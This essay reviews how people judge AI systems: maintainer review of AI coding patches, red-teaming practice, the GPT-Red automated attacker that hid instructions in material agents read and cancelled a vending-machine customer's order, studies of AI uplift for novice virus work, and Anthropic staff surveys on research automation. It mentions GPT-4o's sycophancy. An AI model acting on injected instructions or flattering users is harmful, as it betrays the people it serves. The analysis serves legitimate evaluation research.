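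The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR used this figure as a baseline, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time got an adjusted score of 34 / 68 = 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automated tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something else in the program or did not really fix the reported problem.

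A patch can pass every test and still break something, because the tests cover only the behavior that somebody thought to check. Tests seem to reject valid patches less often than they accept bad ones. When maintainers reviewed failing patches for 27 problems, they found a valid fix for only one of the problems. However, OpenAI has pointed out that the tests in coding benchmarks can also be too strict.

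The human patches make this study unusually valuable because they show how often experts object to work that was good enough. The maintainers rejected about a third of the patches that their own projects had accepted. Not all of these rejections were false alarms. The reviewers lacked some of their usual automated checks, the patches were old, and a project's standards can change. On average, the maintainers rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being acceptable, so many of the objections were probably about details. Still, if testers of AI models flagged 32% of good launches, a flagged launch would have only a 9% chance of being bad, as the third row of the table shows.

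Maintainers' decisions are an imperfect standard in other ways. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of code by AI agents, cites 2014 research on 659,501 proposed changes. In that research, a programmer's earlier contact with a project and personal ties to its maintainers raised the chance of acceptance more than including tests did. METR avoided this bias by hiding who wrote the code. *Merged, Not Measured* also cites a 2026 study of 1,210 accepted bug fixes by AI agents, in which acceptance was a weak indicator of the code's later quality.

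METR's study doesn't show that the 24-point gap holds for current models, because the newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Each model also had only one attempt, with no chance to respond to feedback as a human programmer would. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The comparison is still worth repeating with newer models, because a higher test score doesn't show whether the tests can detect the remaining faults.

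### What red-teamers pay attention to

Hands-on testers also have blind spots, and some of these end up in the benchmarks. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 22 people who create or reuse datasets for red-teaming language models, which are collections of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. Twenty thought of the work as searching an enormous number of possible prompts for as many successful attacks as possible, while the other two thought of it as detecting inappropriate content.

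Nineteen of the 22 tested only single exchanges, with one message and one reply. This saves a lot of work but can't reveal a problem that develops over a long conversation. The interviewees also rarely considered who would use a model or where. A reply that is fine for most adults might be dangerous for a lonely teenager, but the two cases look the same in a dataset that doesn't specify the user.

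Ten of the interviewees reused existing datasets, and they often adopted their definitions of harm too. One concentrated on illegal activities because he considered them more serious than fake news about celebrities. That choice is reasonable, but anyone who later uses his dataset inherits it, perhaps unknowingly. Another interviewee found that a dataset with more than 100 harmful requests consisted largely of the same few requests reworded. A high score on datasets like these can reflect one person's priorities or repeated requests.

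Even experienced testers disagree about what counts as harm. Two interviewees could not decide whether a model that recited a pop song's lyrics had violated copyright. A third, who worked abroad, was unsure how to classify prompts about smoking cannabis because the law was different in his home country. Some of these questions call for a lawyer or a doctor, but none of the 22 interviewees had worked with experts from outside computer science on red-teaming.

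Fifteen of the interviewees were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so the study is more informative about the people who build public datasets than about corporate red teams. The interviews in China by Ren and colleagues reveal more about what happens inside companies. Red-teaming there often took place after the software was finished, sometimes just before release, when a serious finding could mean weeks of extra work for everyone else. One red-teamer said his boss had hinted on the fifth day of testing that they should let the defending team win, to avoid trouble later.

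Another red-teamer's team found that it could interrupt the core functions of a weather prediction system. Managers had liked some of the team's earlier work, but they were furious about this finding and told the team to stop. If a company's records show few serious problems, its testers may have found few, or somebody may have discouraged them from looking.

Working closely with developers can also narrow what testers try. One interviewee said that red-teamers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for faults related to that training and become less creative. The familiarity that makes an insider's judgment valuable can also make it more predictable. Outside experts don't automatically solve this problem. A company that built an AI therapy tool consulted psychologists, but learned from its users that the psychologists' standard questionnaires, which work well in a clinic,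 left many users confused or dissatisfied when an AI system asked the questions.

### How instructions steer a test

What testers find also depends on their instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that the instructions varied widely. Some only told testers to make the AI behave badly, while others named a specific risk and defined it in detail.

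To measure the effect of these differences, the researchers rewrote instructions from five real exercises into 45 versions, covering three types of harm at three levels of detail. The same AI attacker wrote 100 prompts from each version and tried them on five models. The attacks succeeded 22% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14% of the time when they didn't. Including a definition of the harm lowered the success rate from 19% to 15%. Short and long instructions both worked better than medium-length ones.

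Describing the harm in more detail did not have a consistent effect on the success rate. For physical harm, the rate fell from 14.6% with the broadest description to 12.5% with the most specific. For psychological harm, it was 21% with the broadest description, 16% with the middle one and 23% with the most specific. Switching the type of harm changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as switching the target model (1.31).

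The attackers in this experiment were AI systems, so the percentages may not apply to people, who can ignore a bad instruction or ask what it means. The evidence on examples and definitions is also weaker than the evidence on the type of harm, because the researchers compared five sets of instructions that differed in other ways too, rather than adding or removing examples and definitions themselves.

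The broader conclusion seems sound, though. An exercise can't show that a model is free of harms that nobody asked the testers to look for. Feffer and colleagues recommend publishing the testers' instructions, or at least a description of them, along with the results. A company could also let testers choose what to look for during part of each exercise, although the study did not test whether this helps.

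### Automated attackers

People who adapt their attacks to a particular system have defeated defenses that scored well on fixed tests. Until recently, this was a strong reason to expect human testers to stay ahead of automated ones. Most of the red-teamers who discussed automated tools with Ren and colleagues had high hopes for them but did not rely on the ones they had, which they called inaccurate or badly suited to their needs.

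That study appeared in November 2025, and the tools have improved a great deal since. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe an AI system that OpenAI trained to attack other models while training those models to resist it. They tested it on scenarios from a late-2025 contest in which people tried to manipulate AI agents by hiding instructions in material the agents read. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human red-teamers in 13%, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Even GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model without this training, roughly matched the humans when it had to submit an attack without trying it first.

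Humans no longer lead at this kind of attack. The comparison does not cover break-ins to ordinary software or company networks, and the human results came from attacks people wrote for the contest, not from a direct match under equal conditions. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) questions whether success rates from different red-teaming exercises can be compared at all. But a gap of 84% to 13% is too large to dismiss because of differences in setup.

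OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train its next model, GPT-5.6, and reran the contest's human attacks on it, all of which failed. GPT-Red could still write new attacks that worked, though in fewer than 4% of attempts. A company that tested only with the old human attacks, by then a saturated benchmark, would have concluded that the problem was solved. Even an expert's best attack loses much of its value as a test once developers can train against it.

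People may still be better at deciding what to look for. In another test, OpenAI set GPT-Red against an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals, including cancelling another customer's order, but people had chosen those goals. Wallace and colleagues note that humans may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* also calls manual testing critical for discovering new kinds of attack.

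*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) reports that outside testers of GPT-4o's speech mode unexpectedly found that it sometimes answered in an unintended imitation of the user's voice. A system that attacks on command might never report this, because nobody had made it a goal. But an AI system that reviewed thousands of recordings for anything odd might well notice it, and the contest did not test that ability. It is too early to assume that people will keep this advantage for long.

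### The false alarms nobody counted

Skeptics can fairly object that stories like the one about GPT-4o are chosen in hindsight. If users had loved the update, nobody would have written about the testers who thought it felt off, and the testers might have forgotten their concerns. OpenAI has not published how often testers raised similar concerns about other updates. The case shows that testers can notice a problem even when test results are good, but not that a company should usually side with the testers.

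Benchmarks are subject to the same kind of selection. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's engineers created many candidates for the April update and kept only the handful with the best scores on intelligence and safety tests. Some of the rejected candidates may have had serious faults, but nobody hears about bad models that tests stop before release. The testers saw a version that had already passed, so any fault they found was one the tests had missed. If the testers had gone first, the tests might have seemed better at finding faults.

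A company can settle much of this by keeping a log like the one for overrides of a formula. Before each launch, every tester writes down whether she objects and what she expects to go wrong, and the company records the outcome whether or not she objected. It should also decide in advance what counts as a bad launch, because almost any update will draw some complaints that seem to prove an objecting tester right.

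A company could use the log to estimate the rate of false alarms fairly soon. If testers flag four of the first 20 good launches, the true rate is probably between about 6% and 44%, which is imprecise but still useful. Learning how many bad launches they catch would take far longer. If 5% of launches are bad, the company needs about 200 launches to see ten bad ones.

When a company holds back a model because of a warning, a log also cannot show how the launch would have gone. If the possible harm is minor, the company can partly find out by fixing the suspected fault in one copy of the model and comparing that copy with the original in a small, closely watched trial.

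METR's study suggests a quicker method. A company could give testers old versions of its models, some of which have known faults, without saying which ones. Counting the good versions they flag would give an estimate of their false alarms within days. The testers should not have heard about the faults beforehand, so GPT-4o's sycophancy would be a poor choice because it is now widely known in the field.

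## Laboratory skill as a barrier to biological misuse

In the cases so far, the tacit knowledge belonged to the people judging an AI system. The risk that someone might use AI to make a biological weapon also depends on the attacker's tacit knowledge. An attacker without laboratory skill may fail however good the AI's answers are. Experts disagree about how much protection this provides.

### The argument from bench skill

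The case for treating laboratory skill as a barrier has four steps:

1. Making a dangerous pathogen takes bench skill, the ability to make laboratory work succeed in practice.
2. People learn bench skill by practicing, usually alongside someone who already has it.
3. Text cannot fully convey it.
4. So an AI system that answers questions well may add little to what a novice can actually do.

In the 1990s, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie and his colleague Graham Spinardi applied this reasoning to nuclear weapons, and they summarized their work in The Independent. Physicists on the Manhattan Project first thought that the hard part would be producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium, and that turning it into a bomb would be simple. Edward Teller recalled that Eugene Wigner advised him not to join Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, because the job would be too easy. Los Alamos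 eventually needed several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley made a similar case about biology. For her book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, she interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists and studied archives on state and terrorist programs. She found that these programs were slow and expensive and rarely achieved what their sponsors expected. Living organisms behave unpredictably because they are sensitive to how people handle them. Her earlier article, *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), argues that information and expertise were not enough, because success also depended on intangible factors such as how managers organized the work. According to George Mason University (2024), she thinks AI does not remove the barrier, since new tools create problems that take new expertise to solve. Abi Olvera's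 *Tacit Knowledge* also applies the argument to AI and emphasizes the muscle memory people acquire through hands-on mentorship.

This history is good evidence that written instructions and money do not guarantee success. It is weaker evidence that a novice with a chatbot would fail, because none of those programs had an adviser available at all hours to answer follow-up questions.

The argument's third step is much stronger for skills that nobody can put into words than for skills that nobody has written down yet, because a model could learn the latter once somebody writes them down. Critics think the skills nobody can put into words matter less than people assume.

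### How quickly people learn

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) object that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. They wrote the paper for SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI models for biological risks. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision or weeks without it, that carrying out a procedure reliably or recognizing common failures takes weeks to months to learn, and that diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest path to misuse requires only the basic skills.

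As evidence that these skills are attainable, Jia and colleagues cite the 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter a synthetic biology competition each year. Basic skill is therefore common, but most of those students had teachers, so it remains unclear whether a person working alone could acquire it. The claim about the simplest path matters even more, but it is hard to check in public because a detailed defense could help an attacker.

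Technology can also replace part of what a mentor does. Revill and Jefferson argue that information and communications technology has already eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge. A video shows movements that a manual can only describe. A chatbot can go further and coach a novice, who can describe or photograph a failed experiment and ask what probably went wrong.

In September 2026, Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It did not think the model could replace the rare experts needed to make a new kind of weapon.

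### The Virology Capabilities Test

Most biology benchmarks test knowledge that a student could find in a textbook. The nonprofits SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to measure how well models can give practical help with experiments that have gone wrong, according to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) adds that virology experts wrote and reviewed the 279 questions, 172 of which require images, and that the test excludes explicitly hazardous material.

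*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes the format, in which each question comes with four to ten statements and the person or model has to identify all the true ones. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. In 2025 the best model beat 94% of the virologists, even on questions from their own specialties.

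Scores have kept rising. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports a score of about 61% for OpenAI's model, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. The model also scored about 61% on a newer version of the test that makes shortcuts harder, so test-taking tricks probably don't explain much of its lead. These scores are for a version with some safeguards switched off, and they exclude questions the model refused to answer.

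One wrong judgment makes a whole question count as wrong, so the 21.6% score understates how much the experts knew. Suppose every question had five statements and mistakes were independent. Someone who judged 74% of the statements correctly would get 0.74⁵ ≈ 22% of the questions right, compared with about 62% for someone who judged 91% correctly. The virologists also worked without the colleagues they would normally ask.

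The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) supports those who doubt that laboratory skill is a barrier to misuse. Virologists put much of their practical know-how into words, and models now apply it better than most virologists do under test conditions. But the test can only contain knowledge that somebody was able to write down, so even a perfect score would not measure the rest.

### Novices at a computer

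Zhang and colleagues tested whether beginners could get this knowledge from a model. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered questions from six benchmarks, including VCT, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds worked on longer computer-based tasks. Most of the models dated from the first half of 2025.

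With AI, the novices were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They beat experts who had no AI on three of the four benchmarks that allowed the comparison. Nearly 90% reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

This result also supports the critics, at least on whether novices can get expert-level advice. The interval understates the uncertainty for complete beginners, since only ten people answered the written questions and some participants had experience testing language models. The models also often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so some of a model's ability is evidently lost when a person has to ask the questions and choose among the answers.

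### Novices in a laboratory

The largest public test of laboratory performance is a randomized trial by the nonprofit Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). From June to August 2025, participants could spend up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together modeled how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers supplied equipment, materials and goals but no instructions. The AI models had their safety filters off, and the staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

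The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the data do not rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

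The trial was imprecise because the tasks were much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size would miss a doubling of the odds of success about 64% of the time.

Other results are weak evidence of a modest benefit. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome.

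The main result supports the barrier argument's conclusion that a model can answer well and still add little in the laboratory. But some details count against the argument's premises. More than half of the internet group learned to keep human cells alive without AI or a teacher, even though people traditionally learn this from a mentor. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that text leaves something out, but that a novice can learn some of it from a video.

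The trial's results are hard to extrapolate to a real attacker. Participants did not have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials, and they did the steps as separate tasks. A real attacker would face those difficulties, but might have more than eight weeks and more practice with AI. The models tested are also more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case.

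### Bad advice or unskilled hands

Zhang's and Hong's participants used models of roughly the same generation. AI made Zhang's participants four times as accurate but made no measurable difference to how many of Hong's finished the core tasks. Both results can be true without either study being faulty.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a task requires a correct plan and competent execution. Novices find the right plan 30% of the time alone and 60% of the time with AI, and they succeed in carrying out a correct plan 20% of the time. AI doubles the planning score and raises success in the laboratory from 6% to 12%. In two groups of 77, that would be about five successes against nine, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the novices also ask the AI poor questions, the gap shrinks further.

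Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), researchers at SecureBio and RAND, later examined where the participants had failed in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They focused on the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces at a computer and then assemble them by hand. According to the original figures, 56 people in the AI group requested the right pieces but only 12 (21%) completed the task, which made the hands-on work look like the obstacle.

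But many of the 56 had requested wrong pieces as well as the right ones. Participants' notebooks showed that only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method on their last attempt. If those 29 are the only ones who could have succeeded, the success rate for the hands-on part was 12 out of 29, or 41%. Choosing requires no manual skill, and the models had often given wrong advice about it. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

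The finding supports the critics because it means better models could remove part of the barrier. The rest would remain, since 17 of the 29 still failed. The 41% success rate may also overstate how often other people would succeed, because people who plan carefully may also be more careful in the lab.

To find out how much the better advice helps, researchers would need to repeat the trial with current models. Some indirect evidence suggests that practical work remains harder to speed up. Peter Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a September 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but it helps them less in the laboratory. This favors the argument that laboratory skill is a barrier to misuse, although trained researchers have different needs from novices.

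### What experts and forecasters expected

Even a perfect laboratory trial would not give the probability of an attack. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* converts capability tests into estimates of yearly deaths, and concludes that the method needs better evidence for its assumptions. Until then, people have to rely on judgment for much of the answer.

In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament on existential risks, published *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The institute had asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about human-caused epidemics, both accidental and deliberate. The median expert put the yearly risk of one that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI reached several hypothetical capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists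 on a troubleshooting test. These experts evidently thought that a model's answers would matter a great deal, which puts them closer to those who doubt that laboratory skill is a strong barrier.

The institute also surveyed 77 people about the Active Site trial before they knew the results. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report these median predictions for the share of novices who would complete the core tasks (the ratios are calculated from the medians):

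| Group | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The virologists had the most bench skill and made the worst predictions of how many novices would succeed. Perhaps they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, or seldom see beginners work without a teacher. Being able to do the tasks themselves gives them little feedback on how untrained people fare alone. But their predicted ratio of 1.3 was closer than the superforecasters' to both the actual result and the later estimate of 1.42. The groups were small and the differences were not statistically significant, so these results don't show that virologists are bad forecasters in general.

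Forecasters have also predicted benchmark results poorly. Parry and colleagues note that AI's benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected in the near term. So people tended to underestimate how well models would answer questions and overestimate what novices would achieve with those answers.

After learning the trial's results, 65 of the 77 answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They expected 7% of an AI-assisted group to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

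Survey respondents also estimated the outbreak risk under a much worse result, in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Their median estimate rose to 0.7%. That is a smaller increase than the experts in the July study expected from a set of hypothetical capabilities that included a high test score, even though success in a laboratory is closer to the actual harm. The two surveys asked different people about different conditions, so the estimates are not strictly comparable. But a risk model that used the July study to weight test scores and this survey to weight laboratory success could give more weight to the test scores.

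## How insiders misjudge their own systems

Virologists who could do laboratory work themselves were poor at predicting how many novices would manage it. AI companies rely on similar judgments when they ask their staff what a new model can do. The staff have used the model more than anyone else and know things about it that no benchmark measures. But they work for the company that sells it and spend their days talking to one another, which may bias their judgment.

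### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers several ways the company's models could contribute to a catastrophe, including by automating AI research. If AI systems could do nearly all the work of AI researchers, progress might accelerate so much that it upset the balance of power between countries or left people unable to control the results. Anthropic rated this risk "very low" because Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, was not close to automating that work.

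The company's tests no longer supported that claim very well. Opus 4.6 had reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks in one internal set of research problems. On a second set it scored 0.613, when a score below 0.6 would have ruled out that it matched an entry-level researcher. So Anthropic relied mainly on a survey, in which it asked 16 technical staff whether improvements to the tools and software around the model were more than 50% likely to turn it into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of them thought so. Staff credited the model with "raw power" but said it lacked taste, could not manage a vague week-long task by itself and did not know enough about the organization to set priorities.

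METR saw the survey questions, which Anthropic had not published, and released its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* in May 2026. Its most damaging finding is that the lowest probability people could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, which is not very low, they would all have ticked that box, and Anthropic could still have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold.

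The wording also hinted at the expected answer. Staff read in the survey's opening line that it was one of the main inputs for "ruling out or in" a higher level of risk, and the table with the crucial question covered capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered this a minor problem, and it may not have changed anyone's answer, but an unsure respondent could easily tell which answer would cause less trouble.

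Five of the 16 initially chose an option above the lowest. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But even without pressure, following up only with people who gave worrying answers biases the result. Some of the other 11 might also have misread the question, but nobody contacted them, so the follow-up could only lower the count of worried staff.

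One of the five never directly said that the chance was below 50%. According to METR's summary of its original review, the report counted this missing response as a negative one. The accurate result was that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some only after a follow-up, and one did not answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report. According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, some respondents also thought that the model could already replace an entry-level researcher with sufficiently powerful software around it, and in one test an experimental setup more than doubled the model's performance.

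METR also objected to the step from the survey to the conclusion. Even without full automation, AI systems could speed up progress enormously by running all the experiments and analyzing all the results while people chose the direction of research. A perfect survey about replacing researchers would therefore have left much of the risk unexamined.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It had run its own tests of the model, and the public had used it for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. The insiders were probably right, but their survey couldn't show it. A company that relies on weak evidence once without consequences may do so again when the risk is higher.

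Two months later Anthropic surveyed 18 people about its next model, Claude Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the surrounding software. Anthropic suspected that a clarifying conversation would lower these numbers, as it had before, but did not hold one. It based its decision mainly on the judgment of its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of its safety policy, who had talked to employees and watched how they worked. The company called this judgment informed but said its basis was hard to explain to others. The judgment was, in other words, tacit knowledge, and outsiders had almost no way to check it.

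### Programmers who felt faster

The 16 staff also estimated that Opus 4.6 made them 30% to 700% more productive, with a median estimate of 100%. METR was skeptical because it had previously timed people who made similar estimates.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports METR's randomized trial with 16 programmers, who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed tasks their projects needed, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. They completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. When they used AI, they mostly used Anthropic models that were among the best in early 2025. The table scales the results to a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

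| Source of the estimate | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | 61 |
| Machine learning experts' prediction | 62 |
| Programmers' prediction beforehand | 76 |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured time | 119 |

The programmers thought that AI had cut their working time by a fifth, when it had increased it by almost as much. They learned very little from doing the work, correcting their earlier estimate by four percentage points when it was off by 43.

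METR did not find the slowdown again in a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. According to METR (2026), AI reduced working time by 18% for the returning programmers, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the new programmers, the reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some jobs that they did not want to do without AI, and one finished none of the jobs assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged some people. The trial was therefore missing many of the people and jobs for which AI was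 most useful. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models do make programmers materially faster.

So the first trial doesn't show that AI slows programmers down today. It is still good evidence that skilled people can misjudge their own speed by about 40 percentage points without noticing. Nobody knows how large that error is now, so subtracting 40 points from every new estimate would also be a guess.

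A later survey gives some evidence that people still exaggerate. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their gains from AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains. This evidence is weak because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and METR's finding of exaggeration is based on only two people.

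### What "four times as productive" means

In April 2026 Anthropic reported a much larger gain, with technical staff estimating that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. METR describes the source as a Slack poll of 130 people. Anthropic took the figure seriously, but estimated that the overall pace of its AI progress had less than doubled, because research also needs computing power to test ideas.

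Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, objects in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what "four times" meant. Redwood distinguishes several meanings. One is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. Another, which Redwood calls serial labor acceleration, is how much faster everyone would have to work, in meetings as well as at the keyboard, for the company to do equally well without AI.

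The two meanings of "productive" can give very different figures. Suppose a researcher uses AI to make 20 charts in a day, each of which would take a day by hand. By the first meaning, she is 20 times as productive. But without AI she would have made only the two charts that mattered, which would have taken two days. If the other 18 are worth nothing, she is only twice as productive by the second meaning. A busy person answering a Slack poll may well count all 20 charts.

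Redwood's own guess for serial labor acceleration was about 1.55, with low confidence, and it suspected that well-informed Anthropic employees would have said something closer to 1.5 than to 4. It also proposed a rough formula for what such a gain does to the pace of AI progress:

pace = ⅔ × L^0.55 + ⅓.

L is the serial labor acceleration. Redwood assumes that two-thirds of progress comes from better algorithms, which researchers can speed up, and one-third from larger training runs. An L of 1.55 makes progress about 1.2 times as fast, and an L of 4 about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the pace, Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration, would take an L of about 5.3. Anthropic had estimated that doubling would take roughly ten times the gain it observed, or about 40.

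The gap between 5.3 and 40 matters more than the poll result, because a fourfold gain is close to the first threshold and far from the second. Redwood is also unsure of its exponent and considers both 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. With L at 4, these give paces of about 1.3 and 2.1. Anthropic did not publish the model behind its estimate. Both estimates could be right if the poll measured something much looser than serial labor acceleration, but then the figure of four would be of little use for judging risk.

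Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues partly disagree with him, tried to estimate researchers' productivity gain from code output instead of opinion polls. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take up half of a researcher's time and AI helps with nothing else, then under a standard economic model the researcher's productivity rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. If AI also writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same result, as METR's early data loosely suggest, the factor falls to about 2.1. Kwa's central estimate was 2.5, which is lower than the staff's estimate. It is higher than Redwood's guess, but it also covers a later period with better models.

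Anthropic's staff also overestimated what the model had done. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, they claimed several times that it had independently made a major research contribution. Anthropic investigated each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than it had first seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a person's plan. The company acknowledges that it investigated only positive claims, so it would not have found contributions that staff had overlooked.

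When Anthropic's measure of its models' capabilities began to rise faster, the company interviewed the researchers responsible to confirm that people, not AI, had made the advances behind the change. Those researchers knew best what had happened, but they could also be expected to remember their own part most clearly. Anthropic said it would keep monitoring the trend, especially if AI's own contributions could plausibly explain it.

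### Why more colleagues may not help

Colleagues share many of their errors, so surveying more than 16 people and averaging their answers would not remove those errors. Combining the judgments of Goldberg's 29 clinicians, for example, produced only a small gain.

Suppose that *n* people estimate the same quantity, that each person's errors have a variance of σ², and that the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ. The error variance of their average is

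σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

The average of *k* independent judges would have an error variance of σ² / k. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the group is worth:

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For 16 people with a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 16 / 8.5, or about 1.9. For 130 people it is 130 / 65.5, or just under 2, and adding more colleagues cannot raise it above 2.

| Correlation between errors | Worth of 16 people | Worth of 130 people |
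|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 130 |
| 0.1 | 6.4 | 9.4 |
| 0.3 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Nobody has published the correlation for staff at an AI company, so 0.5 is only an illustration. The correlation could easily be higher among people who use the same model, read the same internal channels and have lunch together. Anthropic tried to vary its sample by including people in infrastructure and maintenance roles, which was sensible and probably helped more than doubling the number of researchers would have.

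Adding one outsider can improve a group's judgment more than adding a hundred colleagues. If the outsider is as accurate as a single employee and makes independent errors, the 16 employees and the outsider together are worth about 2.9 independent judges, provided the company gives the outsider about 35% of the weight. If it averages all 17 judgments equally, the group is worth only about 2.1.

The formula also explains why strong agreement is poor evidence of accuracy. When errors are highly correlated, everyone gives similar answers whether or not they are right. A manager who sees 16 nearly identical estimates may conclude the matter is settled, even though all 16 may rest on the same memo.

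### The O-rings

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had burned through a joint in one of the booster rockets after the two rubber O-rings meant to seal it failed on an unusually cold morning.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the records for her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and concluded that the people involved in the launch had mostly followed the rules. Over several years, they had come to regard damaged O-rings as normal. Many people had assumed that NASA managers knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule.

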